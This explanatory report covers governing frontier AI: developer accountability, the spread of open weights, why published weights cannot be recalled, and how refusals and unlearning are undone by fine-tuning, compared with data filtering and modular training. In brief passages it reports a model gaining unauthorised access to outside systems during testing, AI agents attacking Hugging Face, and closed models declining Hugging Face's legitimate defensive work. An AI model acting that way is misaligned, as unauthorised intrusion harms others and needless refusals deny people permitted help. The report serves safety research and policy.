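# Governing frontier AI: holding a few large developers to account while limiting the spread of capable models

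## What is being governed, and why are the two problems linked?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. They include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write text and software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Governing them involves holding the few companies that build them to account for what they build and how they release it. It also involves limiting proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to people and organisations beyond the first developers. Progress on either task can make the other harder, partly because of what a model physically is.

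### Weights

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. A program feeds the model text from websites, books and code, the model predicts the next fragment, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights hold what the model has learned. Developers then train the model further, on much less data, to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This is called fine-tuning, and anyone who has the file can do it too, for a small fraction of what the original training cost.

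Running a model means loading its weights onto chips and computing answers from them, which takes far less hardware than training. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about $25,000 each, the chips would cost about $200,000, not counting servers. Models have grown since then. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a survey by the software analyst firm RedMonk. At one byte per weight and 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, K3 would need 35 H100s just to hold the file, which would cost a little under $900,000 at the same prices. A hobbyist could not afford that, but a university, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group probably could, and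 any of them could rent the chips instead. Much smaller models run on a personal computer. Developers often make these by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

### Degrees of access

The weights of a closed model stay on servers run by the developer or by a cloud company that hosts the model. Users reach the model through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. *Beyond the Binary* still treats the weights as the most important component for governance, because they are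 enough to run and change a model.

There are also intermediate forms of release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access. The more open levels make outside research and audit easier but leave the developer with less control.

| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the model exists | Everything |
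| Staged release | Use successive versions as the developer opens them up | Study misuse between stages, delay the next one |
| Hosted access | Type requests into a website or app | Restrict functions, revoke access |
| API access | Build the model into their own software, sometimes fine-tune it | Track users, limit their volume of requests, cut them off |
| Downloadable weights | Run the model, alter it, disable its content filters | Very little; tracking misuse is difficult |
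| Fully open | All of the above, plus inspect and reuse the training data and code | Very little |

Staged release is a timetable for widening access, and it can end anywhere on the scale. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, and by the end anyone could download the largest. At most levels, a developer can also gate access by choosing who may use the model. Gating works tolerably for a hosted model, because the developer can revoke access, but it is unreliable for a download, because recipients can pass the file on. A leak can also cut a staged release short. Solaiman records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered the model in hosted form.

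### Who builds frontier models, and who publishes weights

The need for computing power is the main reason so few companies train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025, measured in H100 chip equivalents. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under a million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The ranges are wide, and those for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more. Developers also use these chips for work other than training. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 capacity to serve around a billion users, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure.

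OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI acknowledges that its dataset does not capture every owner. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 at $720–740 billion. That total covers far more than frontier training, and Epoch AI cautions that a lot of the world's AI computing power is not used by the top laboratories. The spending figures therefore show how expensive it has become to enter the industry, but they overstate how much of it the frontier developers control.

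The two groups are closely tied. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. They and Microsoft also rent it computing power, sell Claude to their own customers and offer rival models (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Sales through the three companies' cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

A different group of companies publishes most of the strongest open-weight models. In RedMonk's survey, the largest and best-performing ones of 2026 are nearly all Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. DeepSeek is another prominent Chinese publisher. The large American exceptions are Nemotron, from Nvidia, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines. Other American companies publish smaller models, including OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma) and IBM (Granite). Meta announced a smaller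 model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, with the weights to follow. The best-known European publisher is Mistral, which is French. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed and publish the weights of less capable ones.

Publishing a model can make commercial sense. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, IBM sells services around its own models, and the Chinese government subsidises several Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open models only about four months behind the frontier in capability.

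### What accountability consists of

Scholars of government use "accountability" more narrowly than everyday speech does. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a regulator, a court, a single person or the general public. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) lays the process out in order:

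- The actor informs the forum about what it did, by what procedure and with what outcome.
- The forum interrogates the actor, and may challenge whether the information was adequate as well as whether the conduct was legitimate.
- The forum judges the conduct, and consequences can follow.

Theorists differ on who starts the process of holding an actor to account. In Bovens's version, the actor must report regularly, while in Lindberg's, the body that delegated the power can demand an account at any time. A law on AI developers could use either approach or both.

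If any of these parts is missing, what remains is weaker than accountability. A company that publishes a safety report nobody has the power to question is transparent but not accountable in this sense. A regulator that can question a company but cannot fine it or stop a release can do little more than embarrass it.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, has all the parts of accountability, though for a limited purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company disclosed incidents in which its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. Investors can weigh that and decline to buy. They have less leverage once they have bought, because a special share structure concentrates power in the seven co-founders. They are also judging an investment,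 so they consider harm to the public only as far as it affects the company's value.

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the same definition to the AI itself and concludes that people too often can neither question nor sanction today's systems. In practice, then, the duty has to fall on a person or a company, and whoever enforces it has to know which one.

### One operator or thousands

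The developer of a closed model and its few hosts run every authorised copy. They can identify users, limit how much each one asks and block any of them at any time, and a government knows whom to contact with a complaint. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, estimated that 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. Only a company with records of its users could produce that estimate, though it also counts violators whom Anthropic caught late. Having an operator doesn't guarantee enforcement. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that a closed model loses much of the safety advantage that closure could bring if its developer neither monitors use nor enforces its terms.

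Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who runs a copy is an operator, and there may be thousands of them across many countries. The developer has no list of these operators, cannot see what they ask the model on their own machines and cannot switch it off. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta explicitly prohibited this, and RedMonk adds that it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers weights.

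The contrast is smaller for the largest open models. Few people own the hardware to run a model the size of K3, so many will use it through commercial hosts, which governments can regulate like any other company. But a user who wants to avoid those hosts can rent chips and run the model themselves.

Legitimate users can also benefit from running a model outside its operator's control. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face tried to use closed frontier models in its defence, but according to RedMonk, their safeguards made them decline. It used GLM, an open-weight model, instead.

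### How the two problems came to be paired

The pairing of accountability with proliferation has a fairly clear source in a white paper from July 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) had 24 contributors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every contributor endorsed every claim. It defined frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, and argued that three problems set them apart from most other software.

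- **Unexpected capabilities.** Overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, and nobody can test for all of them. Users also find new ones after release, by fine-tuning a model or connecting it to tools.
- **Deployment safety.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users keep finding ways round the refusals. Often the same output is harmless in one setting and harmful in another, which the developer cannot see in advance.
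- **Proliferation.** Training is expensive and running is cheap, so many more people can afford to misuse a model than to create one. Capabilities spread when developers publish weights, when thieves steal them and when other laboratories reproduce the results.

The argument depends on how unexpected abilities and proliferation combine. A developer may release a model without knowing that it has a dangerous ability. If the weights are already public when somebody discovers the ability, it is available to people no regulator can reach, including criminals and hostile governments. This is why the paper describes proliferation as "making accountability difficult". It gives examples that were recent at the time. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A Stanford team then spent less than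 $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to imitate ChatGPT.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. They also saw a drawback to restricting release. They wrote that open models let academics study systems they could not otherwise afford to work with, which improves the public's ability to hold developers to account. As a compromise, they proposed holding back potentially dangerous models until safe deployment is feasible, much as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the affected company has fixed it.

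Parts of the paper are out of date. It put the cost of the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, whereas Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. It also said that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have severely dangerous capabilities, and it expected other developers to take one to two years to match a newly announced model available only through an API.

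The tension it described remains. Solaiman had described it similarly a few months earlier, as a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risk. If governments keep the strongest weights off the internet, a few companies decide who may use the strongest models, on what terms, and how much outsiders can learn about them. Bateman and colleagues observed in 2024 that a small number of for-profit companies already made most release decisions, largely in private. If developers publish the weights instead, more people can use and study the models without those companies' permission, but governments lose the single operator they could order to monitor users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Governments and companies openly divided over this choice in July 2026, when the White House floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models and 235 companies signed a letter against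 restrictions on open ones.

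## Why can published model weights not be recalled?

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its two strongest closed models, and the company took both offline for everyone, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. It could do that because it controlled access to them. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot, because a recall would mean finding and deleting every copy, and nobody knows where all the copies are. Governments and companies can still reduce how many people use a published model, and better defences can reduce the damage it does. Both are more achievable than a recall, but neither cuts off everyone's access to the model.

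### From one file to many

Developers usually publish weights by uploading them to a hosting site, most often Hugging Face. Before the upload, they can still do more testing, delay the release, release a weaker version or decide not to release the model.

A developer could in principle recall published weights by deleting them before anyone downloads them, but after a prominent release there is hardly any time to do so. Kimi K3 is so large that downloading it takes about three hours even at a gigabit per second. Yet five hosting companies outside China, including Together AI and DigitalOcean, had it ready to serve on the day Moonshot published the weights, as 张 reported in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

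Once people have downloaded a model's weights, deleting the page only stops new downloads from that page. The hosting site may have account names or network addresses for some of the people who downloaded the file, and a court could order the site to hand them over. Those records would show who first downloaded the file, but not who has it now. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. That count includes repeat and automated downloads, so far fewer people have a copy, but there are still too many to trace them all.

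Some people who download the weights upload them elsewhere. A hosting site can find and remove exact duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's contents. The developer can send copyright notices to other sites, but this works best when it never gave permission. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants permission free of charge to "any person". A company that has published on those terms would struggle to persuade a court that someone who keeps to them is infringing its rights. Court orders also bind only the people they name and those acting with them, so a mirror in another country may need another court. If weights count as speech, the US First Amendment would protect them against some government orders, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they do.

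Modified versions are harder to find, because changing a single weight changes the file's fingerprint. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe how users fine-tune a published model, merge it with others, compress it, build it into software agents and upload the result for others to modify again. Each round makes it harder to say whose model it is and who should answer for it. Qwen alone is the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, The National Law Review reports. Most derivatives are presumably harmless, but some are made to remove safeguards. The maker of one removal tool claims that people have used it to create more than 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). To remove all versions of a model,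 a hosting site would have to work out which model each file came from, often from the uploader's own description.

The weights eventually end up as private copies on people's disks, possibly on machines with no internet connection. The developer can't see these copies, and the hosting site doesn't control them. A court can order a known holder to delete the file, but it would have to take the holder's word or seize every disk. Recall therefore fails even if every website cooperates.

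### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

A developer that hosts its own model can respond in several ways when something goes wrong after release. Toh and Jain point out that it loses all of these options for any copy someone has downloaded.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The host can record requests and look for signs of abuse | Only the user sees the requests |
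| Rate limits | The host caps how much each customer can ask | The user's hardware sets the only limit |
| Account removal | The host can block a customer | There is no account to block |
| Safeguard updates | The host changes refusals and filters for everyone at once | The developer can publish a new version, and the user can ignore it |
| Correction of faults | The host fixes the fault on its own servers | The user has to hear about the fix and install it |
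| Investigation | The host can search its records after an incident | Records exist only if the user kept them |
| Shutdown | The host can withdraw the model | The copy keeps working |

Developers can still issue safeguard updates and corrections after publishing a model's weights, but these only work if users choose to install them. They help a company that wants to fix a security flaw in a model it downloaded, but they don't stop someone who prefers the flawed version from using it, which is the case that worries governments.

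Hosts don't use these controls perfectly either. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Removing accounts is a weak measure against a customer who can open thousands. But Anthropic did at least find the accounts and count the exchanges, which a developer couldn't do if its model ran on other people's machines.

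### The LLaMA takedowns

The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model is a useful test of takedowns because Meta had not given the public permission to copy it, which put the company in a comparatively good legal position. Approved researchers had to accept a non-commercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, someone posted a link to the full weights on the message board 4chan in early March 2023, a week after Meta began offering them, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

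The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to each other. No central server holds the file, so nobody can take it down for everyone. CyberScoop reported at the time that the model was easily available through various torrents.

Meta asked websites to remove the copies. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made one of these requests public, and Vice covered it. In a copyright notice dated 20 March, about two and a half weeks after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl. The notice alleged that all or most of the repository's "forks", the copies made by other GitHub users, also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

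One letter cleared 403 repositories from GitHub, which probably made the model harder to find for people who were only mildly curious. It worked because GitHub is a single company that receives such notices and acts on them, and no such company controlled the torrents. The episode is weaker evidence about what an all-out legal campaign could have achieved, since Meta published later Llama models itself and had much less reason to keep pursuing the first one.

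Meta has also used legal notices since then. In May 2026, the Heretic project, which distributes a tool for removing safeguards, took down its modified Llama models after a notice sent on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a forum post. The project also set up a mirror in Germany and planned others. If the summary is accurate, the project removed the copies it controlled, but the notice also encouraged it to rely less on any one website.

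### Enforcing a licence

When a developer deliberately publishes a model, its main legal control over users is the licence. Özcan and colleagues conclude from the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models, in breach of their licence, that governments should worry more about who can technically obtain the weights than about what the licence permits.

Enforcement would fail here. Meta would have to learn about the use, identify the people responsible and win a case in a court whose rulings they had to obey. It might manage the first two steps through published research or press reports, but a foreign military has little reason to respect an American judgment. Meta could not check the allegation against its own records, because a downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer. The allegation alone is also little evidence of how much the models helped, or of whether another model would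 have worked as well, but the licence is weak either way.

Licences have more force against companies that do business openly. K3's licence requires any business that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Very large users must also display K3's name. These terms are commercial, but a developer could use the same kind of agreement to require hosts to monitor for abuse, and could sue a host that refused. This would give the developer some control over the hosts that sign, but not over a criminal group with its own servers.

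### The hardware limit

The largest open models are also difficult to run. Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights stored in a 4-bit format, according to NVIDIA's page for the model. Four bits are half a byte, so the file size is:

2.8 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An accelerator such as the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 1,400 gigabytes of weights alone need at least 18 accelerators, about half as many as they would need at one byte per weight. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $450,000.

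The practical minimum is higher because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and these chips usually come in servers of eight. A buyer would probably need three servers, containing 24 chips worth $600,000. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical summary published with the model. This reduces computation, but the selection of weights changes from one fragment to the next, so the others have to stay readily accessible. Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, considers K3 too demanding for consumer hardware, workstations and most types of rented machine.

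Most people who want K3 will therefore use it through a host, and the host can apply every control in the table above to its own customers. In *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, Digital Trends expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer K3 at scale. In mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many different models, according to The National Law Review. The figure excludes models people run on their own machines, but it means that a large amount of use passes through companies a government could regulate.

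American law also makes it easier to act against companies that host a model than against the model file itself. Stout, who opposes bans on open models, notes that placing a Chinese developer on the Entity List, a US list of organisations that face export restrictions, limits what Americans may send to it but doesn't stop them downloading its models. Export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain freely. A ban under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects restrictions on services and transactions to have the best chance of surviving in court. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly thinks that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.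 In July 2026, The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reported that the administration had considered, as one option, an executive order imposing security requirements and liability on US companies that host Chinese models.

### Ways round the hosts

Rules for hosts would reduce use but leave several gaps. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to small specialist firms, can offer a public model, and competition among them pushes prices towards the cost of computing. This leaves little money for monitoring, and a customer blocked by one host can go to another. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, warned that too much regulatory risk for the large cloud companies would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers", as The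 Decoder reported.

Renting bare chips avoids model hosts altogether and need not be expensive. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 24 chips would cost about $1,700 a day, which an organised criminal group could afford if it needed the model for a week. The company renting out the chips knows the name a customer gave, but it doesn't normally see what they ask the model. Governments could require such companies to verify their customers, but they would have to persuade other countries to do the same, since chips can be rented across borders. According to Stout, US officials alleged that Moonshot itself had used export-controlled Nvidia servers by remote access through Thailand.

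Foreign hosts pose a similar problem. The National Law Review notes that companies can host the leading Chinese models anywhere in the world. According to 张, K3 supported Huawei's chips from its first day, so hosts would not need American hardware. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the question of how a US ban would treat a Chinese model that someone had improved and then hosted in Europe. An American regulator could perhaps block payments to such a host or pressure its government, but could not inspect or fine the host as easily as a domestic company.

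The hardware requirement can also shrink. If someone compressed K3 from 4 bits per weight to 2, the file would take up 700 gigabytes and fit on nine accelerators instead of 18. The model would lose some accuracy, which might or might not matter depending on the task. A user who can tolerate slow answers can keep most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper.

Smaller successors are probably the most important gap, because they remove the need to run the large model. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. This was one test in one field, and small models may fall further behind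 on other tasks. But at 4 bits per weight, a model with 120 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on one accelerator, so a skill that governments associate with frontier models can end up on hardware that a small laboratory could buy. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which Willison (2026) discusses as a model for local use, has 30 billion weights. At 4 bits each they need 15 gigabytes, which many personal computers can hold.

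Control through hosts therefore works best against the newest and largest open models and users who want convenience. It weakens as smaller models gain the same abilities, and it was never strong against well-funded groups.

### Old weights and new defences

The harm from a published model also depends on what it can be used against. Suppose a model is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw. Once software companies have fixed those flaws and their customers have installed the fixes, the model is less dangerous, even though every copy still exists.

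Stout argues that open models should be part of this defence. Billions of devices need protection, and expensive subscriptions to frontier models are not a realistic way to provide it. Open models running on individual machines could detect fraudulent emails, review activity logs and sort through warnings. Partly for this reason, the US military research agency DARPA open-sourced the systems from its AI Cyber Challenge, which find and repair software flaws.

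Zhang is less confident. Attackers need only one route that works, while defenders have to cover all of them, and AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust them fully in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. Early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. The balance probably depends a lot on the defender. A large software company can test and install a fix within days, whereas a hospital with old equipment may never install it. Biological threats are even harder to defend against, because vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

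Anderljung and colleagues warned that users keep finding new abilities in a published model, so it can become more dangerous even if its weights stay the same. Better defences have to keep ahead of these discoveries as well as the model's original abilities. A developer therefore has to judge before release how the model might be changed as well as what it can already do.

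## Can a model be made safe enough to publish its weights?

Developers can partly guard against some of the dangers of publishing a model's weights. They can leave specialised knowledge out of the model, and experiments on small models suggest that this works reasonably well for biology. Teaching a model to refuse works much less well, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. No defence tested so far holds against every attack, so a developer also has to estimate how dangerous the model could become in someone else's hands.

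### Why refusals come off

A model gains most of its knowledge in the long first stage of training. The later fine-tuning that trains it to refuse mostly changes how it uses that knowledge. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of how models handle political topics, supports this. One of the models, Yi, detected sensitive topics internally but didn't censor its answers, so detecting a topic and refusing to discuss it appear to be separate.

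Refusals about weapons might work differently, but OpenAI got a similar result with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that some further training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, and that it still did about as well on general science questions.

In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice used purpose-built tools to remove the safeguards from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in minutes. The modified models then responded to requests about making a biological weapon, writing malware to steal credit card data and writing stories about child sexual abuse (Curry, 2026, *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*). This is good evidence that the refusals were easy to remove, but weaker evidence of danger, because a model that agrees to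 help with a weapon may still give useless instructions, and both models were more than a year old.

Other open models share the problem. Google called it "a known technical challenge facing all open models", the law firm Akerman reports. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). Removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that it has become far more accessible within months.

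A developer can also publish a separate filter program that checks requests and answers, but users who run the model themselves can switch it off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Filters and refusals still help honest users avoid accidents.

### Training a model to resist modification

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. In one approach, the developer simulates an attack during training by fine-tuning the model for harm, measures how well this works, and adjusts the weights to make the same attack less effective. After many rounds, removing the safeguards should take much more work, ideally almost as much as training a new model.

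Another approach, unlearning, is meant to disable the knowledge itself. A strong version, circuit breaking, trains the model on both harmful and harmless text, scrambling its internal activity on the harmful text and preserving it on the harmless text. If this works, the model can no longer process text on the dangerous subject coherently but is otherwise unchanged.

Both approaches have done badly in later tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (rounds of adjustment to the weights). Two research teams tested a prominent rehearsal method called TAR and found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection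 quickly wore off, so a company could remove it by accident while adapting the model for harmless work.

Unlearning seems to hide knowledge more than it erases it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so an open-weight developer is conceding a weakness in its own defences. Tse and colleagues also warn that common ways of testing safeguards can make them look more durable than they are.

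Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make this take so much work that fewer people manage it.

### Leaving dangerous material out

If removing knowledge from a trained model is so hard, a developer can try not to teach it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this with biology. Their full filter works in two stages:

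1. A program searches every document for terms from a list, which another AI model compiled from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in. That covers about 92% of the collection, so the slower second stage only has to deal with the rest.
2. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents. It removes those it judges likely to contain dangerous material and lets harmless biology through.

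Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They used the unfiltered collection for some models and filtered versions for others. To filter the data for the main training phase, they used only the word list and dropped every document it flagged, about 8% of the total. This method was deliberately crude and removed a lot of harmless science.

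They measured the result with questions about facts related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

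The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the sensitive papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood these attacks and were more than ten times as durable as models with the best safeguards added after training.

Even so, 10,000 steps isn't much work for a determined attacker, since they took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training material would be harder. The set of papers and test questions they used cost its makers more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would probably be harder to assemble. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much such a collection would help.

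Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied to it during use. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models the relevant abstract, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text beat every defence they tried. An attacker who can find the right text could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. I expect it to add more when the text is long or technical, or when the attacker has to combine many sources.

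The experiment has other limits. The models were small, were not trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. The tests covered one subject and measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out laboratory work. Better attacks than the ones tried may exist.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered the training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the results of filtering depend heavily on how a developer does it. Halving the amount of biology is also a much weaker measure than removing every document that contains suspicious terms, so this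 result doesn't really contradict the earlier one.

### Keeping risky knowledge in a removable part

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including people who develop vaccines. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but at the frontier few could afford to train everything twice. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project of the company AE Studio and Anthropic, propose a way to get both from one training run. It works as follows:

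1. The developer labels the training data as general or as belonging to a sensitive subject, such as virology.
2. The model gets a large shared core and a small extra module for each sensitive subject.
3. When the model trains on general text, the core learns. Now and then the program also switches on a random module, so that the core gets used to working with or without it.
4. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module work together. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time.
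5. After training, the developer can delete the virology module and publish what is left. It can keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users.

To measure how much a model knows about a subject, Roland and colleagues compare it with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to match this model ÷ training the ordinary model received

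A ratio of 1 means the model is as good at the subject as the ordinary model. A ratio of 0.6 means it is only as good as the ordinary model was 60% of the way through training. For a removed subject, a lower ratio is better, though a model always learns something about a subject from general text.

In the main experiment, models with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting modules worked about as well as training separate models on filtered data, and producing five versions took a fifth as much training. Deletion worked better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be in practice. With half the data labelled, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. This is probably because a module that has specialised in a subject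 also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text about that subject.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the removal became more effective as the models grew. That is promising, but Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many weights as the largest of these. The team also used only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning to test whether the models could recover what was removed. *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 600 times as many, so the modular models have passed a much easier test. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

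Related work is moving towards larger models. In December 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) described placing biology knowledge in removable weights of a model trained on Wikipedia. By October 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) had applied the underlying technique to models with 8 and 32 billion weights, but to target unwanted behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge.

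For a company that only wants to publish a safe version, modular training has little advantage over filtering if the data are well labelled. Its appeal is commercial, since the company can publish the reduced model and still sell the full one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentioned the method as possibly promising in a July 2026 company statement. The method would not help if someone stole the full model's weights.

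### Testing the worst case

Testing a model only as released reveals little about what an attacker could turn it into, whatever defences the developer uses. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

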